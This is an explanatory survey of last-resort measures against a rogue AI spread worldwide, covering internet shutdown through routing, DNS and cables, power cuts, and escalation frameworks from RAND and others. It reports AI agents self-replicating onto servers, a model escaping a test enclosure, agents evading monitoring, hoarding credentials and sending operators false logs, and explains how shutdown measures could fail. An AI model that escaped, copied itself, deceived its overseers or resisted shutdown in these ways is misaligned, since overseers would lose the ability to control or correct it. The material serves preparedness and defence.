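# Last-resort measures against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

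## What an entrenched rogue AI is and what a countermeasure would have to do

Last-resort measures against a rogue AI are steps people could still take if a hostile AI system were running on computers around the world and its developer could no longer switch it off. Analysts have weighed five: shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity, destroying data centers (buildings that house many computers), detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, and using other AI systems to hunt down the rogue. All five would also harm people, in some cases catastrophically.

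Most research on dangerous AI concerns prevention, especially alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Planning for what to do if prevention fails is a newer field, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports that its most relevant work had appeared within the previous year. Gruetzemacher's framework sorts incidents by how hard recovery would be and matches responses to them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a short paper for the American research institution RAND, examines three of the five measures and what would have to be true for each to work.

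### Loss of control, rogue AI and entrenchment

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher takes this wording from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, because it confines the term to catastrophic or existential events. Other definitions are looser. Vermeer counts any event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues and also published by RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system and that the consequences could be catastrophic.

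Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected many more definitions of loss of control for Apollo Research in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found no consensus. Some writers reserve the term for systems more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that would include a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file. Definitions also differ on whether control can be regained. In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as Stix and colleagues read it, loss of control meant that there was no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition also includes cases where control can be regained, but only at great sacrifice, and a last-resort measure is useful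 only in those cases.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. It is entrenched when it runs in many places, on systems people depend on, so that no single operator can stop it. The dependence matters as much as the number of copies. If the AI runs on the same machines as a hospital network or a payment system, finding those machines does little to solve the problem, because switching them off hurts the people who rely on them.

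Entrenchment can also begin without an escape. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Ordinary customers could grant much of that access, since firms and governments have strong economic and strategic reasons to use AI in high-stakes work and to give it more permissions there.

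### Three situations that call for different responses

The first case is a system that misbehaves on its developer's own servers, which is close to the present situation. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents could plausibly have begun a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of them works on its own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. Such a deployment would be only minimal, and it would run on machines that the company owns and can turn off.

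A system that has escaped to a handful of machines elsewhere is a harder problem, but still a local one as long as investigators can identify the machines. The owners or the authorities can then disconnect them or cut their power. Vermeer argues against using nuclear weapons in such a case because, where people can identify specific targets, cutting the electricity to a cluster of data centers would probably work and cause far less damage.

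Last-resort measures are for a system that has spread across many countries and into essential services. Gruetzemacher expects little middle ground between an incident confined to one data center and one this widespread. Once an incident spreads beyond a single data center, he thinks closing two or three is unlikely to be enough, because the incident would probably involve distributed copies or many agents acting together. No country could manage such an incident unless other countries cooperated or it violated their sovereignty. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

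### How far present systems are from entrenchment

Published evidence shows AI systems with some of the capabilities an entrenched AI would need, but far from all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems do not consistently show the relevant capabilities in deployment. In the laboratory, models that behave in worrying ways typically fail at something basic or get caught. Loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, which the report described as "beyond current systems". On self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto new machines, the report drew on a 2025 evaluation of two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were uneven.

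Newer tests show a steep rise in success rates. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were copying a smaller, publicly available model, because they have no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Several publicly available models copied themselves, the best in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, such a model copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents after a single human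 instruction.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions were easy. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defensive layers that a real company would run, and the instructions named the target in advance. They think the main bottleneck in the wild would probably be finding suitable machines, because few computers on the internet have the hardware to run a capable model. But a modest success rate per attempt is not very reassuring when a copy can try again, and the newest company model in the test dates from March 2026.

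The agents in this experiment copied models because people told them to, so the result does not show that they would be inclined to do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Its evaluators saw no spontaneous attempts in that period. Other researchers have provoked attempts in the laboratory, for instance by telling a model that its operators were about to replace it. When Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a test enclosure in 2026, it did not copy itself.

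Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered the full capability and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies they had on it had conflicting results. The review covers systems only up to the middle of 2025, before most of the rise that Air and colleagues measured. Its criticism of method still applies to their experiment, however, since success against an undefended test server is weak evidence of success against a defended one.

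In 2024 METR described the further step, "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, and it treats this as a distinct class of threat. Acquiring enough computing power to run one copy of itself leaves an AI some way short of that, and further still from staying embedded in essential services while defenders in many countries try to remove it. None of these evaluations tests whether an AI could hold out for months against a determined response, or keep hardware in repair without people. The gap is therefore still large, though nobody has measured its full size, and the part that researchers do measure has been closing fast. The companies' own rules are less useful as a warning than they were, because Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category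 that no longer holds up a release.

### What such a system would need to keep running

An AI system is software, but it runs on physical things, and those are what most countermeasures attack. Gruetzemacher calls them survival dependencies and names at least five, roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer from their shutdown, from least to most:

- data centers
- networks, including the internet
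- autonomous robots
- production, meaning factories and what supplies them
- the generation and distribution of electricity

He argues that an advanced AI needs all five to function at global scale, but that some would be enough on their own for it to survive in one place or region. Removing one dependency might therefore break up a worldwide system but leave parts of it running. He also doesn't assume that anyone will know which data centers or power lines the AI relies on, so authorities may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. He sees this as the main reason to fear widespread collateral damage.

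The claim that all five are necessary looks too strong for any AI that exists now. A present-day model doesn't need robots or automated factories, because human technicians replace its failed parts and human workers make new ones. It would need them only once it had to do without people. Until then it depends on human labour, which the list leaves out. People could withdraw that labour without bombing anything or causing blackouts, provided they knew they were working for the AI.

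Attacking something the AI depends on achieves containment, which means the AI stops spreading and acting, even if copies survive. Eradication means removing every copy that could start again. Ordinary cybersecurity practice also separates the two, and Gruetzemacher builds on it, calling the later step "threat neutralization." He insists on both because if a containment measure is lifted too early, the AI may return once the power or the network comes back, either from a copy that someone missed or from one that it had hidden in advance.

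Every measure is therefore under time pressure, because containment does more damage the longer eradication takes. Gruetzemacher mentions one sure solution, which is never to lift the measure completely. Networks could stay disconnected after the electricity returns, for example, or people could replace all the network and computing equipment. He doubts that any society would choose this unless the harm from the AI had come close to existential.

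### Degrees of severity

Gruetzemacher's scheme separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible." Governments need a plan for containment, eradication and recovery in the first case. No such plan would help in the second, so the only useful preparation is to build systems beforehand so that the situation cannot arise. He suggests, for instance, that robots should stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure periodically renews their authorization, and that every large power system should keep a physical shutdown that hacking cannot bypass. If regaining control were impossible, humanity might go extinct, or it might survive but be permanently marginalized.

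Stix and colleagues instead place loss-of-control scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence. They distinguish "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (their example is human extinction). A world in which people survive without power over their future is a clear case of "impossible" for Gruetzemacher but fits less neatly into these categories. His distinction is more useful for emergency planning because it depends on whether a response could work, though officials in the middle of a crisis might not know whether one could.

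Among the recoverable cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from hostile systems. For an accident, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Against a hostile system he recommends deliberate escalation, in which people hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone. He then grades responses in three classes:

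- Class 0 involves no significant restriction of critical infrastructure. People watch the system more closely, isolate particular machines and at most disrupt a single data center.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure in earnest. Authorities split or shut down networks, close computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disable robots and coordinate across borders.
- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production. It would probably affect billions of people through medical care, food and water, and he reserves it for the point at which humanity is about to lose control of its future.

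Shutting down the internet and closing data centers are Class 1 measures, and cutting off electricity is a Class 2 measure. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would create the same conditions as Class 2 by force. Hunter AI, which is built to find a rogue AI and remove it from the machines it occupies, has no settled class. Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" under Class 0 but assigns Vermeer's version to Class 1 in a footnote, and elsewhere suggests that such AI would be more useful for eradication than for containment.

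His proposed rule for moving up the ladder is that the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage from the response. This is sound when harm builds up gradually and visibly. It works less well against a capable AI that does little harm until it is ready, because the AI may already be entrenched by the time the damage reaches the threshold.

His grid for hostile systems sets strategic capability against entrenchment:

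| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | "Self-exfiltration window": a strong system has just gained its independence but still relies on computers that people can identify | "Rogue AI": a power-seeking system sits deep in infrastructure, may control money or physical assets, and prepares for attempts to contain it |
| **Less capable** | "Nuisance rogue": a system resists shutdown and could do real harm, but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain | "Swarm": modest self-copying agents occupy cloud servers and consumer devices; each is unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate |

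Gruetzemacher keeps the name "rogue AI" for the top right cell, though all four examples meet the broader definition. Last-resort measures concern only the two cells in the right-hand column. A swarm is hard to remove because it is so widespread, so a measure against it should be judged mainly by how many machines it reaches. A capable entrenched system may also have foreseen the measure and prepared for it, and then reaching many machines will not be enough.

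### The RAND paper and the tests a measure must pass

Vermeer chose his three measures (HEMP, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools) because each could conceivably have global reach and the United States might feasibly carry it out alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI that is spread across the world or soon will be, is closely integrated with key systems, can survive without human maintainers, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. He also assumes that someone has already determined that the danger to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government is likely, imminent and catastrophic. Gruetzemacher also sets detection and verification aside, so both analyses begin after what may be the hardest decision.

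Vermeer's criteria exclude local measures, such as splitting networks or cutting power to particular data centers, and nontechnical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI, although he thinks both are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He also dropped military strikes on power or computing infrastructure and high-powered microwave attacks after what he calls a cursory examination, because he judged them difficult to scale to the whole world. He therefore does not properly analyze cutting off electricity or destroying data centers. Gruetzemacher ranks power cuts and data-center shutdowns by severity but does not test whether either would work. The two works are also less independent than they look, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

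Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. His criteria select for unilateral action at short notice, but he finds such action risky and probably insufficient. He therefore argues for planning and coordinating before a crisis, and above all for preventing one.

Together, the two frameworks require a measure to reach enough machines in enough countries that the surviving copies cannot carry on as before. The measure must also take away something the AI needs, because cutting off people's communications while the AI keeps its own would help the AI. The effect has to last until eradication is complete, so a blackout that a society can bear for only a week would not be enough if the search for copies takes a year. In his discussion of HEMP, Vermeer adds that the attack must do more harm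 to the AI's ability to pursue its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. This applies equally to the other four measures. Entrenchment makes it the hardest test to pass, because the AI runs largely on the same machines, cables and power lines that people would need to fight it.

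## Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop a rogue AI from copying itself onto more computers and to stop its existing copies from acting together. Vermeer points out that this would contain the AI but not eradicate it, because copies already running would keep going. People would then have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to organise the work.

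A rogue AI needs far more network capacity to spread than to coordinate its copies. If a model's files fill 500 gigabytes, copying them takes about seven minutes over a data-center link of 10 gigabits per second, 11 hours over a good home connection of 100 megabits per second, and 46 days at one megabit per second. An instruction from one copy to another might be only a few kilobytes, which would take a fraction of a second over even the slowest of these links. A shutdown that leaves some slow connections working would therefore hinder spread much more than coordination. Copies that had agreed on a plan beforehand might not need to exchange messages at all.

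### Withdrawing the routes between networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks belonging to internet providers, companies, universities and government bodies. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of numerical addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares this announcement with others it holds, stores the best path and passes it on. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours look for another path among their stored announcements and report the destination as unreachable only if they find none. No central office directs this process. *BGP in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, notes that there isn't a single authoritative list of routes, since each network has a slightly different one.

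Vermeer's first way of shutting down the internet would go through the Tier 1 providers, the backbone companies that can reach the whole internet through free, reciprocal agreements with one another. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, he expects that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. He sets three conditions:

- The US government could take control of all or nearly all of these companies at the same moment.
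- Once in control, it could halt their routing quickly.
- The AI could not put together fast connections of its own through smaller networks and private links.

The first condition alone is very hard to meet, because most of the companies are probably outside the United States and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Controlling only the American ones might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, which would leave an AI free everywhere else. A fast shutdown is also doubtful, because networks follow different policies, and monitoring systems would detect an anomaly this large and might automatically reverse or filter it.

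Vermeer thinks the third condition may be unrealistic against a highly capable AI, and the number of networks supports his view. APNIC counted about 77,900 networks in January 2026, of which about 11,400 carried traffic for others. The ISP Column (2025) found 83,739 on an ordinary day in May 2025. Both totals are well below the roughly 200,000 Vermeer mentions, but 11,400 networks that can carry other networks' traffic still leave many possible detours. However, APNIC also reports that the average path across the internet keeps getting shorter as the network becomes more centralised, which favours his plan.

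On 30 August 2020, a fault at the American backbone provider CenturyLink disrupted its network for about five hours, and its routers kept advertising paths that no longer worked. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, saw worldwide traffic fall by about 3.5%. Other networks routed around most of the damage. Losing every backbone provider at once would be much worse than the sum of such failures, because traffic could no longer detour through the other providers. But this has never happened, and Vermeer's "nearly the entire Internet" is an untested judgment.

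Vermeer also considers the cryptographic certificates that networks can use to check one another's route announcements. Five regional registries stand at the top of that system, so a government would need the cooperation of far fewer organisations. But few networks use the strictest version. In a 2022 survey that Vermeer cites but calls unrepresentative, only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested it. Networks that never check certificates would keep accepting the same routes if the certificates were revoked.

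### Taking away the names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers need. A phone or laptop sends its query to a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries a root server to find the directory for .com, then queries that directory to find example.com, and so on down to the address. Resolvers store the information they receive, which is called caching. According to *Why Most People Haven't Heard of the DNS Root Server System* by ISC, a root server operator, resolvers answer over 90% of queries from their caches, and only one in every 5,000 to 10,000 queries reaches a root server.

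Vermeer's second way is to shut down the root. He finds it more tractable than controlling the backbone, because only 12 organisations operate the 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. However, each of the 13 is a name shared by many machines. In *The Root of the DNS*, Huston (2025) counted 1,907 copies at 1,513 sites around the world.

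The plan depends on the United States being able to shut down all 12 operators' servers at once. The operators work independently, and ISC says that a court injunction against one would not affect the others' operations. In their *FAQ*, the operators say that they may politely decline or ignore requests to block particular countries or networks. That policy covers ordinary requests, though, and is weak evidence of how an American university or company would respond to an emergency order from its own government. Most of the nine American operators would probably comply. An incomplete shutdown would achieve little, since every root server holds the full list and resolvers can turn to any that still answer.

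Even a complete shutdown would take effect slowly. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. The website-monitoring company Pingdom gives the same estimate and expects the first failures within minutes. The operators give a longer figure, since resolvers may keep root records for up to two days. The delay would be longer still if the servers lost contact with the outside but kept running. Bhatia (2020), in *Doomsday and the DNS resolution*, concluded that if India were completely cut off from the rest of the world, the root servers inside the country would keep answering for seven days after their last update.

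Huston explains that a resolver can also do without root servers by storing the entire root list, which took up 2.2 megabytes in March 2025. The list is digitally signed, so anyone who gets a copy from a third party can check that it is genuine. The signatures expire after about two weeks, but the addresses in the list change only occasionally, so software that ignored the expiry date could keep using an old copy for much longer. Vermeer's third condition, that local copies would not be enough to replace the root, would therefore hold only against people and programs that had not prepared.

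His remaining condition is that the AI needs domain names, and he doubts that it does. He calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". A program can store the numerical addresses of its other copies and contact them directly, as some malicious software already does. A less capable AI might have more trouble, especially if it relied on rented servers and commercial services whose software constantly looks up names. It might lose many of its tools within two days. But hospitals, banks and emergency services rely on the same lookups, and they would lose them at the same time without having prepared. Shutting down the root would probably hurt people more than it hurt a capable AI.

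### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The third measure would disconnect the wires at the points where they come together, whereas the first two leave them in place. An internet exchange point is a site, often inside a data center, where many networks connect to shared equipment and exchange traffic. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents, according to the estimate Vermeer uses.

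Vermeer does not believe that anyone could disconnect all of these quickly enough to help. He cites counts of more than 1,000 and more than 1,500 exchange points. The lower figure now looks safer. The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that tracks the network's resilience, reported 1,102 in one international database in September 2025, and that month it also revised its own counting method, which reduced its total. Vermeer puts the number of cables, active or planned, at more than 600. SubOptic's *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (2025) counted 570 in service and 81 planned in February 2025. A year later, the map published by TeleGeography (2026), a telecommunications research company, showed 694 cable systems and 1,893 landing stations, where cables come ashore.

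He therefore suggests concentrating on the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables. He thinks disabling these could probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Part of his evidence is a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia, which, if correct, would make that one county a major chokepoint.

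The claim that 70% of the world's internet traffic flows through Loudoun County, Virginia, is almost certainly false. LIRNEasia's *Physical underpinnings of the Internet* quotes an article that traced the figure to the county's own marketing materials. *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* (Stronge, 2019) tested it against TeleGeography's data. The Washington area, which includes Loudoun, had about 9% of both the United States' international internet capacity and its data centers. Its share of American cloud availability zones (groups of data centers that cloud companies run as separate units) was higher, at 30 to 40%. Only 23% of the world's international capacity connected to the United States at all. These figures don't measure traffic directly, and counting data centers ignores their size, so they don't give the true percentage, but they make 70% very hard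 to believe, even for 2016.

The claim that the internet has a few chokepoints is weaker without that number, though exchange points in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo do carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Much traffic also never passes through a public exchange, because large content companies connect directly to other networks and own private fibre, sometimes including undersea cables. Vermeer concludes that even losing every exchange point would probably slow global traffic without halting it. Disconnecting the cables by hand at hundreds of sites would take thousands of people and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. Explosives or power cuts would require fewer people, but he thinks there are too many sites to destroy without foreign cooperation.

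According to APNIC, a fire at the Ramses Central telecommunications hub in Cairo in July 2025 killed four people, seriously disrupted internet and telephone services and led the stock exchange to suspend trading. Routes from four Egyptian networks changed visibly in the global routing tables. Egypt as a whole stayed online, so the loss of the hub did not isolate the country's machines.

Physical disconnection has one advantage over the other two methods, which is that an AI cannot use software to reconnect an unplugged cable. It would probably be most useful against spread between continents, where a few hundred cables carry nearly all the traffic and satellites could replace only a small part of their capacity. Copies on the same continent could still communicate over the terrestrial network.

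### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Nobody has tried to shut down the global internet, but governments have shut it down within their own countries many times. In the early hours of 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government had the country's internet providers disconnect. James Cowie of the monitoring company Renesys reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) that about 3,500 routes vanished almost simultaneously, leaving nearly every Egyptian network unreachable from abroad. Service returned on 2 February.

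Egypt therefore met two of Vermeer's conditions for routing (control and speed), but a worldwide shutdown would face different circumstances. A handful of companies provided most of Egypt's internet access, and they all answered to one government. Even then, the shutdown was incomplete. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians dialled foreign internet providers over ordinary telephone lines. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia across Egypt kept working throughout. Withdrawing routes stops outsiders from finding a way in but does not always stop machines inside from sending data out, so a thorough shutdown also needs filtering.

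Iran cut most of the country off from the internet for about a week in November 2019 and for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel. On 8 January 2026, as protests spread, the government imposed a much longer blackout. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at around 1% of normal, and broader access began to return only towards the end of the month. Iran had spent years building a domestic network so that banks and public services could keep working when the country was cut off from the global internet, but many domestic services also failed in the first days.

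The connections that survive a shutdown matter more for an AI than for a population. Tens of thousands of Iranians had smuggled in terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The authorities jammed the signals and searched for the equipment, and service became poor in many places, but videos of the protests still reached the outside world. Although this left some 90 million people with almost no internet, a few working terminals could be enough for an AI to coordinate its copies. Spreading through them would be slower. At a typical upload speed of 10 to 20 megabits per second, a 500-gigabyte model would take roughly two to five days to send.

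Starlink would be less of an obstacle to a shutdown led by the United States, which, unlike Iran, has authority over SpaceX. A few companies operate most of the world's satellite internet capacity, so it might be easier to switch off than the thousands of networks on the ground, provided that the AI had not gained control of the satellites or ground stations. But China and other countries have their own satellite systems, so shutting down satellite internet would also require international cooperation.

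Both governments were also trying to silence people, who are easier to cut off than software. Most Iranians lost access because they had no terminal and no technical skill. A rogue AI would search continuously for surviving links from every machine it occupied. A blackout that removes 99% of ordinary traffic should therefore not count as 99% effective against an AI.

### When responders lose their own tools

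On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the private network that links the company's data centers. The command instead disconnected the entire network, and a fault in the tool that should have blocked it let it through.

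An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's name servers were designed to treat losing contact with the data centers as a sign of a faulty connection, and to withdraw their own routes in response. All of them now did so at once. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them, so every Facebook domain name stopped working.

The engineers couldn't repair the fault remotely because the network they normally used was down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centers. Getting them inside took time because Facebook had designed the buildings and equipment to resist physical tampering. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge when service returned could have damaged electrical systems. Facebook had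 rehearsed large failures, which helped it restart gradually.

This accident affected only one company, its staff knew the system, and the internet and telephones still worked elsewhere. After a worldwide shutdown, every responder would face the same problems as those engineers, with nobody outside the shutdown to call for help. The people hunting for copies of the AI would lose email, cloud storage, remote access and, in many places, telephone calls, since much of the telephone system now runs over the same networks. The AI would lose some of these too, but its copies could keep working on their own. Governments would need radio links, printed contact lists and agreed procedures before they could safely cut anything, as well as a plan for turning the network back on.

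### The cost of a day offline

Estimates of the cost of a shutdown come from national cases and vary a good deal depending on what economists count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put Egypt's direct loss at about $90 million over five days, or $18 million a day. This covered only lost sales of telecommunications and internet services. It left out online trade, tourism and call centers, so the true loss was higher, perhaps several times higher.

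*The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity* (2016), a Deloitte study for Facebook, estimates the losses to the wider economy. A highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants, compared with $6.6 million for a country with medium connectivity and $0.6 million for one with low connectivity. For the United States, this comes to around $800 million a day. Applying the highest rate to the whole world's population gives a loss of about $19 billion a day, or roughly 6% of daily world output. The figures are ten years old, and most economies have since moved more of their business online.

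Another method estimates the loss from a country's output, the share of it that depends on digital business and the length of the shutdown, then adds an allowance for knock-on effects. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used it in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016), which covered 81 shutdowns in 19 countries, and NetBlocks' shutdown cost calculator builds on his work. The result depends heavily on the assumed digital share. If a tenth of world output stopped, the loss would be about $30 billion a day before any knock-on effects.

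These methods may overstate the damage from a short interruption, because people postpone purchases and catch up later. They almost certainly understate the damage from a long one, because they multiply a daily loss by the number of days, as though the tenth day cost no more than the first. They also rely on cases in which foreign banks, suppliers and software companies were still running, and in a worldwide shutdown those would fail too. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the activities that rely on the internet, and a factory that cannot order parts or pay its staff will eventually stop entirely. These methods do not estimate when that would happen, or how many people would die if the shutdown lasted.

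Tens of billions of dollars a day is therefore a reasonable minimum for planning, though it is not a forecast. At that rate, a shutdown of a few days would still cost far less than the catastrophe Vermeer assumes, so cost alone would not rule it out. But he expects other people to eradicate the AI while the internet is off, and that could take months.

### Cutting off part of the network

Gruetzemacher agrees with Vermeer that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that authorities could instead split the network into parts or cut off selected regions, which could still seriously disrupt an AI that relied on links between them. He concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading globally.

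Splitting the network, or segmentation, avoids the hardest of Vermeer's conditions because a government can act on the providers in its own territory without controlling foreign ones, as Egypt did. If it cuts only international connections, domestic payments, hospitals and emergency services can keep much of their network, and so can the people searching for the AI. The searchers could check one region at a time and reconnect it once they trusted it, which is not possible while infected and clean regions exchange data freely. Segmentation should also be much less disruptive than a full shutdown, though Iran's experience suggests that domestic services fail in unexpected places unless engineers have designed them to run without international connections.

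| | Full shutdown | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must cooperate** | Nearly all backbone providers, or most governments | One government and its providers, for each part |
| **Effect on the AI's spread** | Large if nearly complete | Large between parts, small within each |
| **Effect on coordination** | Limited by whatever slow links remain | Limited for the same reason, with more links left |
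| **Tools left to responders** | Radio, and whatever they prepared in advance | Most domestic networks |

The usefulness of segmentation depends on where the AI already is. Splitting the network could help most in Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window, before a newly escaped system has spread, when it might keep the AI in one country or one company's cloud. If copies already exist in every segment, each segment still has to deal with its own, and the split only prevents them from sharing new capabilities and computing power. Gruetzemacher warns that network measures rest on the assumption that the AI depends on infrastructure authorities can reach, while a sophisticated AI may have moved to consumer devices and other systems not considered critical.

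Countries would also have to choose segmentation early, when the evidence was weakest. Because it would cost less than other kinds of shutdown, they would be more likely to act early and could more easily reverse a mistaken decision. Judging by Egypt and Iran, it is also the only kind of internet shutdown that any government has shown it can carry out.

Shutting down the internet would work better with equipment built for the purpose. Vermeer says that prompt physical disconnection is probably infeasible unless engineers restructure the internet to allow it. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher proposes that regulators install the means to split national networks in advance, and that any such cut-off should disconnect the network if the mechanism fails. That default makes sense when the danger is a runaway interaction between systems. But a hostile AI that could interfere with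 the mechanism could take a whole country offline whenever it chose, a risk Gruetzemacher does not discuss. A cut-off that several people had to operate by hand at separate sites would be harder to misuse, but slower.

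## Cutting off electricity

Unlike an internet shutdown, a power cut would stop a rogue AI's copies on every machine that lost power, at least until the electricity returned. How feasible and harmful a cut would be depends on whether it covers one site, a region or a whole country. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Vermeer as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone only has to unplug a cable, but that acting on a global scale is "almost impossible". A local cutoff is that easy for someone inside the data center with the operator's permission, but much harder for an official outside.

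### The Brown University white paper

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. They place the power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

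| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Detect and monitor the AI** | Its developer, or the firm using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| **2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials** | Developer, cloud provider | It holds passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
| **3. Shut down the model** | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
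| **4. Shut down the building** | Data-center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| **5. Force network companies to disconnect it** | Backbone providers, exchange points, the building's owner | One missed route is enough for the AI, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| **6. Disconnect the site from the grid** | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

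The first two steps already look unreliable. According to Colgan and colleagues, tests show signs that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring, and agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

The sixth step matters only when the others fail. That could happen because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI is using the monitoring and credentials against their owners, or because people can't agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable AI could cause all of these by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues don't regard the combination as an unlikely coincidence. But an AI could also deceive a utility's staff, so the same argument counts against the power cut.

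Their main scenario falls between a fault that the developer can fix and an emergency so grave that officials would quickly ignore the law. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so step 3 fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke and step 2 fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

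According to the white paper, a power cut would probably be most wanted in this scenario, where the AI is dangerous but runs on hardware that investigators can identify. The paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty in physically locating the AI, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The AI may be hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

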